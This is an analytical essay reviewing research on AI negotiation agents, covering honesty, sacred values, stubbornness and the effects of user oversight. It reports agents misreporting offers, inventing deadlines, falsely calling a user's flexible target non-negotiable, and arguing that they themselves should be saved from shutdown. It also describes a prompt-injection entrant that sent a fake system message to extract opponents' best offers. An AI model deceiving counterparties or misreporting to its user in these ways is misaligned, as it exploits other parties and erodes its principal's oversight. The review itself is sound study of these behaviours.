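In one negotiation over salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17. After two copies of a model trained together, the seller opened by asking for $7.00 and saying it wanted a fair price for both parties. The untrained seller had said much the same while asking for $5.50. GPT-5.2 gave the trained seller 0 for honesty, although its opening message contained no false figure. Some of the measured fall in honesty may therefore come from agents making the same polite remarks alongside greedier offers. An instruction not to lie would do little to restrain such an agent. Its principal would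 also have to tell it what price to consider fair.

When both sides had trained for profit, they also left money unclaimed. In one condition, where only the buyer knew both sides' limits, their joint surplus fell from 90% to 83% of what was available because they reached fewer deals.

Other evidence suggests that some lies help the agents that tell them. In Elias and colleagues' game, allowing an agent to misrepresent how much it valued items raised its average reward by about 0.05 over the baseline. The baseline agent might also have deceived, since GPT-4 sometimes feigned interest in worthless items without permission. The gap could therefore have been larger for an agent that never lied.

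The clearest case is "Inject+Voss", an entrant in the MIT competition. It sent opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. According to MIT Sloan, the message assured them that their answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible." The agent then used the answers against them. It was among the best at claiming value, but ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction. A principal who forbids lying gives up this tactic and the money it makes, at least until developers build agents that don't fall for it. The competition's value-claiming score may also overstate what the tactic is worth to a business, because agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so the same opponent could be tricked repeatedly.

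## Moral demands that cannot be traded

An agent that must not lie can still agree to any price, but some principals want to rule out certain deals whatever the other side offers. A family selling land, for example, might insist that the community garden on it survive. How the family's agent should bargain depends on whether the family values the garden highly or treats it as sacred.

### What no price can buy

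If the family has a strong preference, the garden has a price, even if nobody has worked out what it is. Let m be the money the family receives, and let s be 1 if the garden survives and 0 if it doesn't. The family's utility is then

U = m + V·s,

where V is what the garden is worth to it in dollars. Suppose V is $300,000 and the family would take $400,000 from a buyer who kept the garden. It would want at least $700,000 from a buyer who built over it.

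If the garden is sacred, no value of V is high enough. The family ranks outcomes lexicographically, which means it prefers any outcome where the garden survives to any where it doesn't, and compares the money only if the garden survives in both or in neither. It would therefore rather keep the garden and receive $1 than lose it and receive $50 million.

Suppose a developer would pay up to $500,000 for the land but insists on being free to build anywhere on it. The family's minimum is $400,000, so they could agree on a price, but there is no deal because the developer won't accept a restriction and the family won't sell without one. If the family only had a strong preference for the restriction, it would still refuse $500,000, but a developer with a more profitable project could get the land by offering $800,000. A family that holds the restriction as a sacred value would refuse any price.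 Someone who sees the family turn down $500,000 therefore can't tell whether it has a strong preference or a sacred value.

The family loses $50,000 by refusing a price of $450,000, but it is no worse off by its own ranking, because it preferred keeping the land and the garden to any deal available. An agent that closed the sale would have raised its agreement rate but left the family with an outcome it ranked below no sale.

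The two sides may still find a deal if they redefine what they are bargaining over. The developer asked for the whole site without restrictions, but may only need room for forty flats. If the garden covers a third of the land, the family could sell the other two-thirds. Or the family may care that the neighbours have a garden, but not that they have this one, in which case the developer could move it. Neither solution puts a price on the garden. Both depend on one side having demanded more than it needs, which an agent can discover only if it knows why its principal made the demand. An agent told only to preserve the current use cannot tell whether its principal would accept moving the garden.

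A lexicographic ranking makes the family hard to exploit only while refusing protects the garden. The family would refuse millions from the developer, but suppose that unless the family sells first, a bank will seize the land and sell it to the developer, leaving the family with $100,000 after its debts. A neighbour would keep the garden, is willing to pay $450,000, and knows how the family ranks outcomes. The neighbour can offer just $1 more than the debts, and the family will accept because it ranks saving the garden and getting $1 above losing the garden and getting $100,000.

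Strict rankings also lead to odd choices under risk. If one contract carries a 1% chance of losing the garden and another a 0.9% chance, the family has to choose the second even if it pays $300,000 less. Few principals who write "at any cost" into a prompt mean this. They would do better to name the terms the agent must refuse and say how much risk they will tolerate.

### Offering money anyway

Experiments with people suggest that offering more money for something sacred can do harm, whereas the lexicographic model predicts that it has no effect. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Participants read hypothetical peace deals in which their own side gave up something many of them held sacred, such as land for the settlers or the right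 of return for the refugees. Some read only the basic deal, while others read it with either an added material benefit or a symbolic concession in which the other side gave up something it held sacred.

Among participants who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal and the symbolic concession reduced it. The ranking described above predicts neither result. Under that ranking, extra money should make the deal look no worse, because the person loses the same sacred thing but ends up slightly richer. A natural explanation is that the offer of money is insulting because it treats the sacred thing as something for sale. A symbolic concession shows that the other side is also giving up something that money can't compensate for.

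Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) found a similar backlash in Iran, among a minority of participants who regarded the country's nuclear programme as sacred. Both studies measured reactions to hypothetical deals, and nobody lost a real settlement by objecting, so the results are better evidence about what angers people than about what they would sign. They still give people a reason to worry about being represented by an agent that answers every refusal with a higher offer. That approach is sensible when haggling over a chair, but it could end a negotiation with someone who considers the land sacred.

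### Walking away from a land sale

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses, tests language models on a land sale much like the family's. In "Site Purchase", the seller will sell only if the site keeps its current use, and the buyer will accept no limit on future use. Their price ranges overlap, but the seller's ranking is lexicographic and the buyer's demand is just as firm, so the agents should recognize that they cannot agree and leave.

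The researchers used this exercise to choose the models for their main experiments. Two copies of the same model bargained with each other, and the researchers kept the model only if every run ended without a deal. Failing models often kept haggling over the price, as though enough money could make up for the lost use, or obscured the conflict with wording that a lawyer would not accept. The researchers began with 326 models and ended with 13, but they also removed models for technical faults, for failing a different negotiation and for being near-duplicates of others, so these figures do not give a pass rate for this exercise.

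An agent can pass the test without being firm. A sale requires both agents to agree, so a run ends correctly if either one holds out. A seller willing to give up the site's current use would still pass if the buyer insisted on a contract that said so openly and the seller then refused to sign, or if the two ran out of rounds while arguing about price. The test also counts every agreement as a failure. That is fair here because the exercise fixes both demands, but an agent that left at the first sign of conflicting demands would also pass, while missing the chance to sell the family's other two-thirds.

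Some models that passed this screening still made deals they should have refused. In later exercises where a good deal was possible, most models never accepted less than they could get by walking away. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 kept to this limit 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 about 98%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models may sometimes put closing a deal ahead of its terms. An error rate of a few per cent may be tolerable when each error costs a little money, but it is much worse for a principal who sends an agent into hundreds of negotiations in which it must never sell the garden.

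*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to see which side gave way. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, each model bargains over a price with a program whose limits the researchers know. In some episodes, the seller's minimum price is above the buyer's maximum. For example, the model might have a limit of $90 when buying from a program that will not sell below $100. The program never breaks its limit, so any deal means the model has broken its own and cost its principal at least $10.

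The benchmark reports two agreement rates, one for these impossible episodes and one for episodes where a deal makes sense. An agent that accepts everything would score 100% on both, which is the worst possible result on the first and the best on the second. Reporting them separately matters because Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents and found that the strongest models closed nearly all the possible deals but still differed in how much of the surplus they won and how well they obeyed the rules. A high agreement rate is therefore no longer strong evidence of good judgement.

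TERMS-Bench tests obedience to a price limit, and a model might treat a moral limit differently. An easy extension would have the program offer increasing amounts of money for a term the principal has forbidden. If the model accepts the term at $800,000 but not at $500,000, it has treated the demand as a strong preference rather than an absolute limit.

No published experiment seems to have done this, or to have compared bargaining agents that hold sacred values with agents that don't. None seems to have instructed bargaining agents to follow named ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, and compared their payoffs. The Kantian agents of Lu and colleagues come closest, but they learned their morality through training, and the formula behind it gives half the weight to the agent's own expected payoff, so a large enough gain can outweigh the Kantian part. The seller in "Site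 Purchase" has an untradeable demand, but the exercise has only one right answer and no seller without moral instructions for comparison.

### Stubbornness without a moral reason

Researchers have studied stubbornness in agents that had no moral instruction. An agent must be somewhat stubborn to uphold a moral demand, but these studies can't show whether a moral instruction would make it stubborn.

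Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tried to measure rigidity directly. Their agents bargained over the price of a house. The seller could accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had bargained over the same house.

To each negotiator's series of offers, they fitted an S-shaped curve,

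y = d + b·tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and y the price offered. The value of a determines how quickly the offers move from one level to another, and b how far they move. Most of the movement happens within about 1.32/|a| turns. In a negotiation of T turns, the rigidity score is

1 − 1.32/(|a|·T).

If nearly all the conceding in a ten-turn negotiation happens in two turns, the score is 0.8. An agent that concedes steadily throughout scores close to zero.

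| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

By this score, people were more rigid than every group of model buyers, although they settled halfway between the two limits. The buyers with the highest scores also paid the most. This makes sense because the formula leaves out b, the size of the concessions. A buyer who raises their offer by $9,000 in one jump and then stops gets a much higher score than one who adds $10 every turn.

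The score is meaningless for a buyer who never changes its offer, because b is zero, the curve is flat, and any value of a fits it equally well. GPT-4.1 mini's buyers may have been the firmest of all, since they started at $225,000 and typically bought at that price, the best they could have got. Shah and colleagues instead treat these buyers' near-zero score as a sign that they were too compliant. Elsewhere, the paper describes the score as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an offer, which is a different quantity.

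A second set of tests comes closer to measuring rigidity in the relevant sense, which is failing to adjust when circumstances make it worthwhile. The researchers varied the quality of each side's alternatives and the time pressure it faced. With a full description of the house in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini settled at a median of $232,500 whether the seller was in a strong or a weak position. With o4-mini, strong sellers got $226,300 and weak ones $235,000, the reverse of what bargaining power should produce. Removing the description of the house and its neighbours lowered GPT-4.1 mini's price to $225,000 in every scenario, so an irrelevant change to the prompt affected its price more than a relevant change in bargaining power did. These models seem insensitive to their situation, which would make them bad at handling a moral demand, since an agent also has to recognise when somebody has met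 it.

Firmness can improve a bargainer's outcome even if it has no moral basis, as the theory of commitment implies. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop poster, studied nine versions of language models dividing a set of items that each side valued differently. They also included some simple programs, among them a rigidly selfish one called "Tough". They then treated the choice of agent as a game in which each principal decides which agent will bargain for it.

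Tough exposed consistent weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, while OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and best combined high total value with fairness. An agent can do badly against a program like Tough either by giving in or by refusing and getting nothing, so the result doesn't prove that the weaker models were too soft. A moral agent that holds out for an even split might also gain from its firmness, but Tough gained any advantage it had without concern for fairness.

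Models also differ in how easily they give up a position on a moral question. In the second experiment of the Harvard student project, Amangeldi and colleagues had five models debate in pairs. In the debate scenario, a system failure was about to shut down one of two models permanently, and the debaters had to choose which to save and try to reach consensus. They had no system prompt, so the debates show default behaviour. The students ran 400 debates of one, three, five or seven rounds, and the ranges below cover all four lengths.

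| Model | Changed its partner's mind | Changed its own mind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35–40% | 2.5–12.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 22.5–32.5% | 0–2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5–10% | 2.5–12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5–7.5% | 25–40% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.5–7.5% | 25–40% |

Each model took part in 40 debates of each length, so 2.5% is a single debate. Grok yielded at most once in 40, while Claude and Llama yielded between 10 and 16 times. More discussion raised the agreement rate only a little, from 28% in one-round debates to 36% in seven-round ones, and the students attribute most of the increase to Claude and Llama giving way.

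Grok and GPT-5.1 usually argued that they themselves should be saved, and both kept to that choice in 90 to 100% of debates. Gemini was nearly as hard to persuade but chose to save itself only 30% of the time. The table therefore doesn't simply contrast principled models with unprincipled ones, because a model can be stubborn on its own behalf or on another's. The students credit Claude and Llama with intellectual humility, but the same behaviour could come from a habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking.

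The debates also lacked most of what makes bargaining difficult. The choice had no middle option, neither side could offer anything in exchange, and failing to agree carried no penalty. In a separate experiment without debates, the students found that prompts describing a model as compassionate or self-preserving shifted its choices by 10 to 20 percentage points. They did not use those prompts in the debates. Doing so could have shown whether a compassionate instruction makes a model defend others more firmly or give way more often.

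### Training opposed agents to agree

If agents with conflicting values get stuck, a developer might train them to find plans both can accept. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to do this. They wrote 25 pairs of opposing characters, such as one who follows protocol strictly and one who improvises, and had another model generate 1,100 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a hospital has a single ventilator and two critically ill patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands.

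Two copies of the model, each playing one of the characters, discussed a dilemma for up to seven turns. GPT-4o mini judged whether they had settled on a concrete plan. If they had, it scored a summary of the plan from 0 to 5 for what the researchers call collective agency, a mixture of knowledge, benevolence, the power to act and the capacity for growth. Discussions that produced no such plan scored zero. The researchers repeated each dilemma eight times and trained the model to make the discussions with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

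They then tested the model on 100 new dilemmas with new pairs of characters. It resolved conflicts substantially better than a version trained alone for the same ideal, scored about as well on the ideal, and kept its general abilities. The training did more to make good answers consistent than to improve the model's best answers.

This is encouraging for disputes where both sides can give something up. However, the characters' values were not sacred. The prompt told each agent to stay true to its own character's aim while taking the other's into account, and the score did not measure how much of either aim the plan preserved. Training therefore rewarded discussions in which the strict character abandoned the protocol, as long as the resulting plan sounded wise and benevolent.

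Suppose six of the eight discussions of a dilemma end in plans that score 4, and two end in impasse and score 0. The average is 3, so each success is one point above it and each failure is three points below. Training therefore pushes the model away from each failure three times as hard as it pushes it towards each success. It does this even if the two discussions failed because an agent correctly refused to give up something its principal held sacred.

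A model trained this way could therefore be especially unreliable in "Site Purchase" or as an agent for the family with the garden, though nobody has tested it in either case. To prepare it for such principals, a developer would have to add dilemmas in which one side has a demand that cannot be traded, with full marks for leaving without a deal when no plan can meet that demand and no marks for a plan that quietly drops it.

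## Whether the results predict more capable agents

A principal who gives an agent a moral instruction today will probably be using a stronger model than most of those in these experiments. Elias and colleagues used GPT-4, entrants in the MIT competition used GPT-4o mini, and Yadav and colleagues ran their full set of nine pairings on models from 2024 and early 2025. Most of those agents also divided imaginary money or points. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has since let stronger agents trade real belongings. The employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively seem to have gained little from it, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

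### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees in San Francisco bought and sold things through Claude agents. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat platform, and the employees could not step in.

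Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market was real, and the employees did not learn which until after they answered a survey. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

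One employee wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." About 41%, or roughly 28 people, asked for aggressive bargaining, according to dgallitelli, a blogger who read the experiment's technical appendix.

The table shows how aggressive instructions and the stronger model affected bargaining results. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the published estimates and p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero.

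| Comparison | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive seller: gain within the seller's own price range | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller: price received | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
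| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer: price paid | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The median item sold for $12, so two or three dollars is a substantial difference. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle from a Haiku seller and $65 for the same bicycle from an Opus seller.

The figures support a more modest claim than Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instruction. Aggressive buyers may have saved as much as $3.30 an item, more than the estimated saving from using Opus, or they may have overpaid by more than $4. This range is too wide to support dgallitelli's stronger claim that prompting is a placebo.

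The experiment was also much better designed to measure the effect of the model than the effect of the instruction. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and the same item often sold in several markets, so it could compare the prices that Opus and Haiku agents got for the same item. Employees chose their own instructions and kept them in all four markets, so comparing aggressive instructions with others means comparing different people with different belongings.

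That problem shows up in the sellers' prices. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more. Anthropic therefore measured how much of the range between the minimum price and the asking price the agent captured. Suppose two sellers would each accept $30 for a lamp. One asks $50 and gets $40, and the other asks $70 and gets $50. Both captured half the range, although the second made $10 more. Anthropic's adjustment is right if aggressive sellers just owned more expensive things, but if asking for a lot is part of bargaining aggressively, the adjustment removes some of the effect it is supposed to measure.

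Even a precise estimate of zero would be weak evidence about moral instructions, because Claude sorted the interviews by whether the employee had asked for aggression. The comparison group could include generous people, selfish but polite people, and people who had no view on style. An employee might ask for a friendly agent out of self-interest, because they will see the buyer again at work. To test a moral instruction, Anthropic would have needed to assign one at random, for example by telling half the agents in two of the markets to seek a price that was fair to both sides.

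### Where prompts mattered more

A second experiment points the other way. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write prompts for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test both as often as they liked. Their bonus rose with the surplus their agents won, so they all had the same self-interested goal.

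The results varied widely anyway, and Imas attributes 63% of the variation to differences in the prompts' text. The prompt writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17%. When people bargained over the same car themselves, their results varied less, if anything. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, reports that about 35% of the human deals were even splits, compared with 14% of the agents' deals. If those figures are right, people who bargain for themselves have a habit of fairness that they don't always write into a prompt.

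Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with that of Imas and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Imas and colleagues measured the effect of the whole prompt, while Anthropic measured the effect of one feature of it. Suppose half of all aggressive prompts tell the agent to open low and concede slowly, which saves $3 an item, and the other half tell it to insult the seller, which costs $3 an item. The average effect of aggression is then zero, even though the first kind of prompt saves $6 an item compared with the second. Similarly, in the MIT competition, warmth and dominance together explained at most 1% of the variation in payoffs.

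The participants in the car experiment also put more work into their prompts than Anthropic's employees did. They wrote what Imas calls a strategic playbook and revised it after watching it fail. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Imas, reports that the good prompts described a strategy and overall goals, while the bad ones set strict limits such as a maximum price. Anthropic's employees had a short chat in which they could mention a negotiating style. Their agents also traded cheap goods in a market with other buyers and sellers, so a hard bargainer could gain less from any one opponent than an agent in the car experiment, which had $4,000 at stake and nobody else to deal with.

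The experiments also gave conflicting results about the effect of the model. According to Imas's slides, better models made "not much of a difference", but the slides don't name the models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found large gaps between nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025. Stanford HAI's description of overpaying buyers was based on this study. The agents haggled over real products such as phones, cars and houses. Every buyer was told to get the lowest possible price and every seller to maximise profit, so the study varied the model while keeping the instructions self-interested.

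OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it did not earn the most as a seller because it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 earned the most, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger ones got better prices in both roles. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When a GPT-3.5 buyer faced different sellers, its average discount varied by 14.9 points, but when a GPT-3.5 seller faced different buyers, the discount varied by only 2.6 points.

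A prompt with a detailed strategy might make up for a weaker model's lack of skill, which would explain why the choice of model mattered less in Imas and colleagues' experiment. The agents in the other two experiments had short or generic prompts and had to work out their own strategy. Or Imas and colleagues may have compared models that were close in ability. Testing both weak and strong models with short and long prompts would distinguish between the two explanations.

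If the first one is right, a principal with a strong model can worry less about how to phrase a strategy, but not necessarily less about the aim. A strong agent can work out how to get a low price without being told, but it can't work out that its principal would rather pay a fair one. Similarly, Bronevetsky expects that once developers train agents specifically to negotiate, results will depend more on the principal's main directives and less on their wording.

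### When the user is watching

In nearly all of these experiments, the principal has no further role once the agent has its prompt. In practice, people check on their agents and approve the final deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such oversight changes how agents bargain.

Pan and colleagues used newer models than the other studies: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and three Qwen models from 2026, along with the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents played seven games, including an ultimatum game over $100, sales of a car and a bicycle, and two games where players divide several kinds of item. The same model played both sides. In one condition, each agent had its user's preferences in the prompt. In the other, one agent could consult its user in private and needed the user's consent to the deal.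 GPT-5.6 Terra played the user. They ran 100 negotiations for each game, model and condition, or 11,200 in total.

The study also included two intermediate conditions. In one, a passive user answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you". In the other, an opening-only user gave real guidance before the negotiation and then became passive.

| User | Change in own payoff | Misbehaved towards own user | Misbehaved towards other side |
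|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Having an active user made agents bargain harder. On average, they opened with more demanding offers and conceded in smaller steps. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed condition in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% when there was no user. One user explained that a figure was only a target and warned the agent not to make up a firmer limit, but the agent still told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Schelling described this kind of commitment, except that here the agent made it up. Agents that made up such commitments earned little more than agents that didn't.

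Misbehaviour, such as misreporting an offer, claiming to have sent a counteroffer that the agent never sent, or inventing a deadline, had essentially no correlation with payoff. That is mildly good news for principals who want an honest agent. But most of the false statements to the other side were mistakes about the state of the negotiation, so they don't show how much a well-chosen bluff would earn.

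The effect of having a user differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19% and misbehaved in over half of its negotiations. GPT-5.6 Terra gained about 10% and misbehaved in 2%. Claude Sonnet 5's average gain of 1.7% was not statistically significant. That average combines a 26% gain in a simple price negotiation with a 23% loss in a negotiation over a service contract.

None of these agents had a moral instruction. Pan and colleagues also removed strategy instructions from the games they borrowed, so that these would not confuse the comparison. Still, the results give reason to doubt that any experiment in which a fair agent bargains alone shows how it would bargain with a user involved. If an agent is prompted to be fair and its user keeps asking whether it can get a bit more, it has two instructions, and the user's is more recent. An agent that splits evenly in the laboratory might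 drive a harder bargain with its user present, or it might tell the other side that fairness forbids a concession its user would gladly make.

The user in these games was itself a model, which is another reason the results may not hold in practice. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated interactions with a parallel experiment on 290 people. In some scenarios people bargained with an AI hiring agent, and in others they dealt with an AI that might be hiding information. The simulated people's assigned personalities strongly affected some outcomes, while changes to the AI had little effect. Among real people, personality hardly mattered, but how openly the AI showed its reasoning mattered a good deal. A model told to be agreeable may act out the description more consistently than an agreeable person would, so experiments between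 models could overstate how much a sentence about character changes behavior.

### What greater ability could change

The newer the models in a study, the less the study tends to reveal about moral instructions.

| Study | Newest models | Instructions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Elias and colleagues | GPT-4 | Prosocial, Machiavellian, deceptive, none |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Participants' own prompts, scored for warmth and dominance |
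| Yadav and colleagues, all nine pairings | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Fair, greedy, selfless |
| Amangeldi and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fair, self-interested (matched pairs) |
| Ferraz and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Five levels of selfish personality |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Aggressive or not, chosen by participants |
| Yadav and colleagues, added games | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 | Fair, greedy, selfless (no fair proposers) |
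| *Used Car Salesbots?* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | None |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 | None |

Predicting how more capable agents would respond to a moral instruction therefore requires knowing why the older agents got their results and whether greater ability would remove the cause.

Much of the advantage of fair pairs came from the mistakes of selfish ones. In the Harvard students' single-offer game, for example, competent selfish players would have collected as much as the fair pairs did. Warm agents in the MIT competition also benefited by avoiding impasses. If stronger agents stop walking away from profitable deals, both advantages should shrink. There is some evidence that stronger agents walk away less often. Opus agents closed more deals than Haiku agents in Anthropic's market, and the newer models in *Used Car Salesbots?* reached agreement nearly every time.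 But o3, which was among the stronger models in its study, still lost many deals by holding out.

The hard proposer in the earlier $10 example earns more than the fair one only if enough responders accept $2. Nearly all competent, selfish responders will accept, so against them the hard proposer will average close to $8 and the fair one $5. Competent responders who are fair-minded will all refuse. When responders are competent, the hard proposer's earnings therefore depend on what share of them are fair-minded rather than on how erratically they play.

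With several rounds, a strong greedy agent may not have to take that gamble. In the five-round games of Yadav and colleagues, greedy Claude Opus 4.8 proposers that answered directly did at least as well against every kind of responder as they could have by always offering half. They lost only time by asking for more first, since they could still offer an even split in the last round. That would change if delay significantly reduced their gains, or if the other side remembered the opening demand and chose to deal with someone else.

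### Closer obedience

Stronger agents may also follow moral instructions more exactly. Opus 4.5 followed style instructions closely: when an employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent stayed in character through every listing. Talking like a cowboy costs no money, though, whereas a fairness instruction matters most when following it means giving up money.

The ultimatum games give mixed evidence on that harder test. Claude Opus 4.8 responders told to be fair held out for $5, but GPT-5.1, given a description that put fairness above personal gain, accepted €8 out of €40 every time. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues also found that models differ in how well they follow instructions, even when they reach similar deals. The agent that called its user's flexible target non-negotiable broke an explicit instruction.

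If agents followed instructions more exactly, the choice of moral instruction would matter more. Against a greedy proposer, a Claude responder earned $4 more under the fair instruction than under the selfless one. The older models, which followed both prompts loosely, earned an average of only 38 cents more. A principal who wrote "be generous" but meant "be reasonable" lost little with those models and could lose a great deal with one that follows instructions more closely.

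Ability could also help a moral agent find trades that satisfy its scruples without giving up much. A fair agent might notice that the landlord cares about the length of the lease and the tenant about the paint. The family's agent might suggest moving the garden. General bargaining skill has clearly improved. GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students in the *PieArena* exercises. Zhu and colleagues also gave models extra scaffolding built on joint intentionality, the idea of two parties pursuing something together. It helped weaker models a lot and the strongest ones much less. This may be because the strongest models already look for shared gains, in which case an instruction to care about the other side would add little to the joint surplus. But those agents were not bargaining under a moral constraint, so the results don't show how well they would find trades that a particular principal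 could accept in good conscience.

### Stronger opponents

As a principal's agent becomes more capable, so may its opponents. A perceptive opponent could work out that it is facing a moral agent and offer it the least it will accept. Suppose the responder is the fair-minded one from the earlier theory, with an α of 1, who accepts $6.67 or more out of $20. A cautious proposer that offers everyone $10 gives this responder $3.33 more than necessary, while a more perceptive one offers $6.67. However, the responder benefits from the same improvement if the proposer used to offer $1, because it rejected that offer and got nothing. A fair-minded responder should therefore gain from a more perceptive opponent if earlier offers were below its minimum, and lose if they were above it.

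A selfless agent has no such protection. Greedy proposers running on Claude Opus 4.8 took far more from selfless responders than those running on the older models did. They asked for a lot, and the responders agreed. The proposers couldn't see the other agent's prompt, so this is not evidence that Claude recognised a selfless opponent.

Outside the ultimatum game, the nearest thing to evidence of exploitation comes from Anthropic's mixed markets, where stronger and weaker models traded with each other. Opus saved buyers $2.45 in a comparison of prices for the same items. This is a better guide to a weak buyer's disadvantage than the raw averages, which cover different goods. In those averages, which dgallitelli reproduces, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Haiku sellers got $18.84 from Opus buyers, slightly more than Opus sellers did. These results don't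 show how a moral buyer would fare, since that buyer could be weak or strong.

A more capable agent might instead notice that someone is trying to exploit it. In the MIT competition, GPT-4o mini agents believed a fake system message and revealed their best offers. Newer models might not make that mistake, but in *Used Car Salesbots?* even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were fairly credulous towards better-informed opponents, though they still won most of the surplus. Anthropic expects agents in commercial markets to face attempts to extract secrets or plant instructions. Its office market, where colleagues traded under friendly conditions, did not test how well Claude resists such attempts.

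The principal may not notice that an agent has bargained badly. Anthropic's employees gave Haiku's deals a fairness rating of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If people don't notice when a weaker model loses them money, they probably won't notice when a generous instruction does, and they would have no reason to change the prompt.

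Greater ability also doesn't determine how an agent treats others when its prompt doesn't say how to. dgallitelli cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which 25 models played cooperation games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated the most, in 71.5% of its choices. Anthropic's models still cooperated 57% of the time in final rounds, when a purely selfish player never would. A strong agent that cooperates by default needs less moral instruction than GPT-5 mini, which kept 92% of the money in the ultimatum game. But the cooperative agent may need a firmer minimum for the deals it accepts, because an opponent that has dealt with the same model before will expect it to cooperate.
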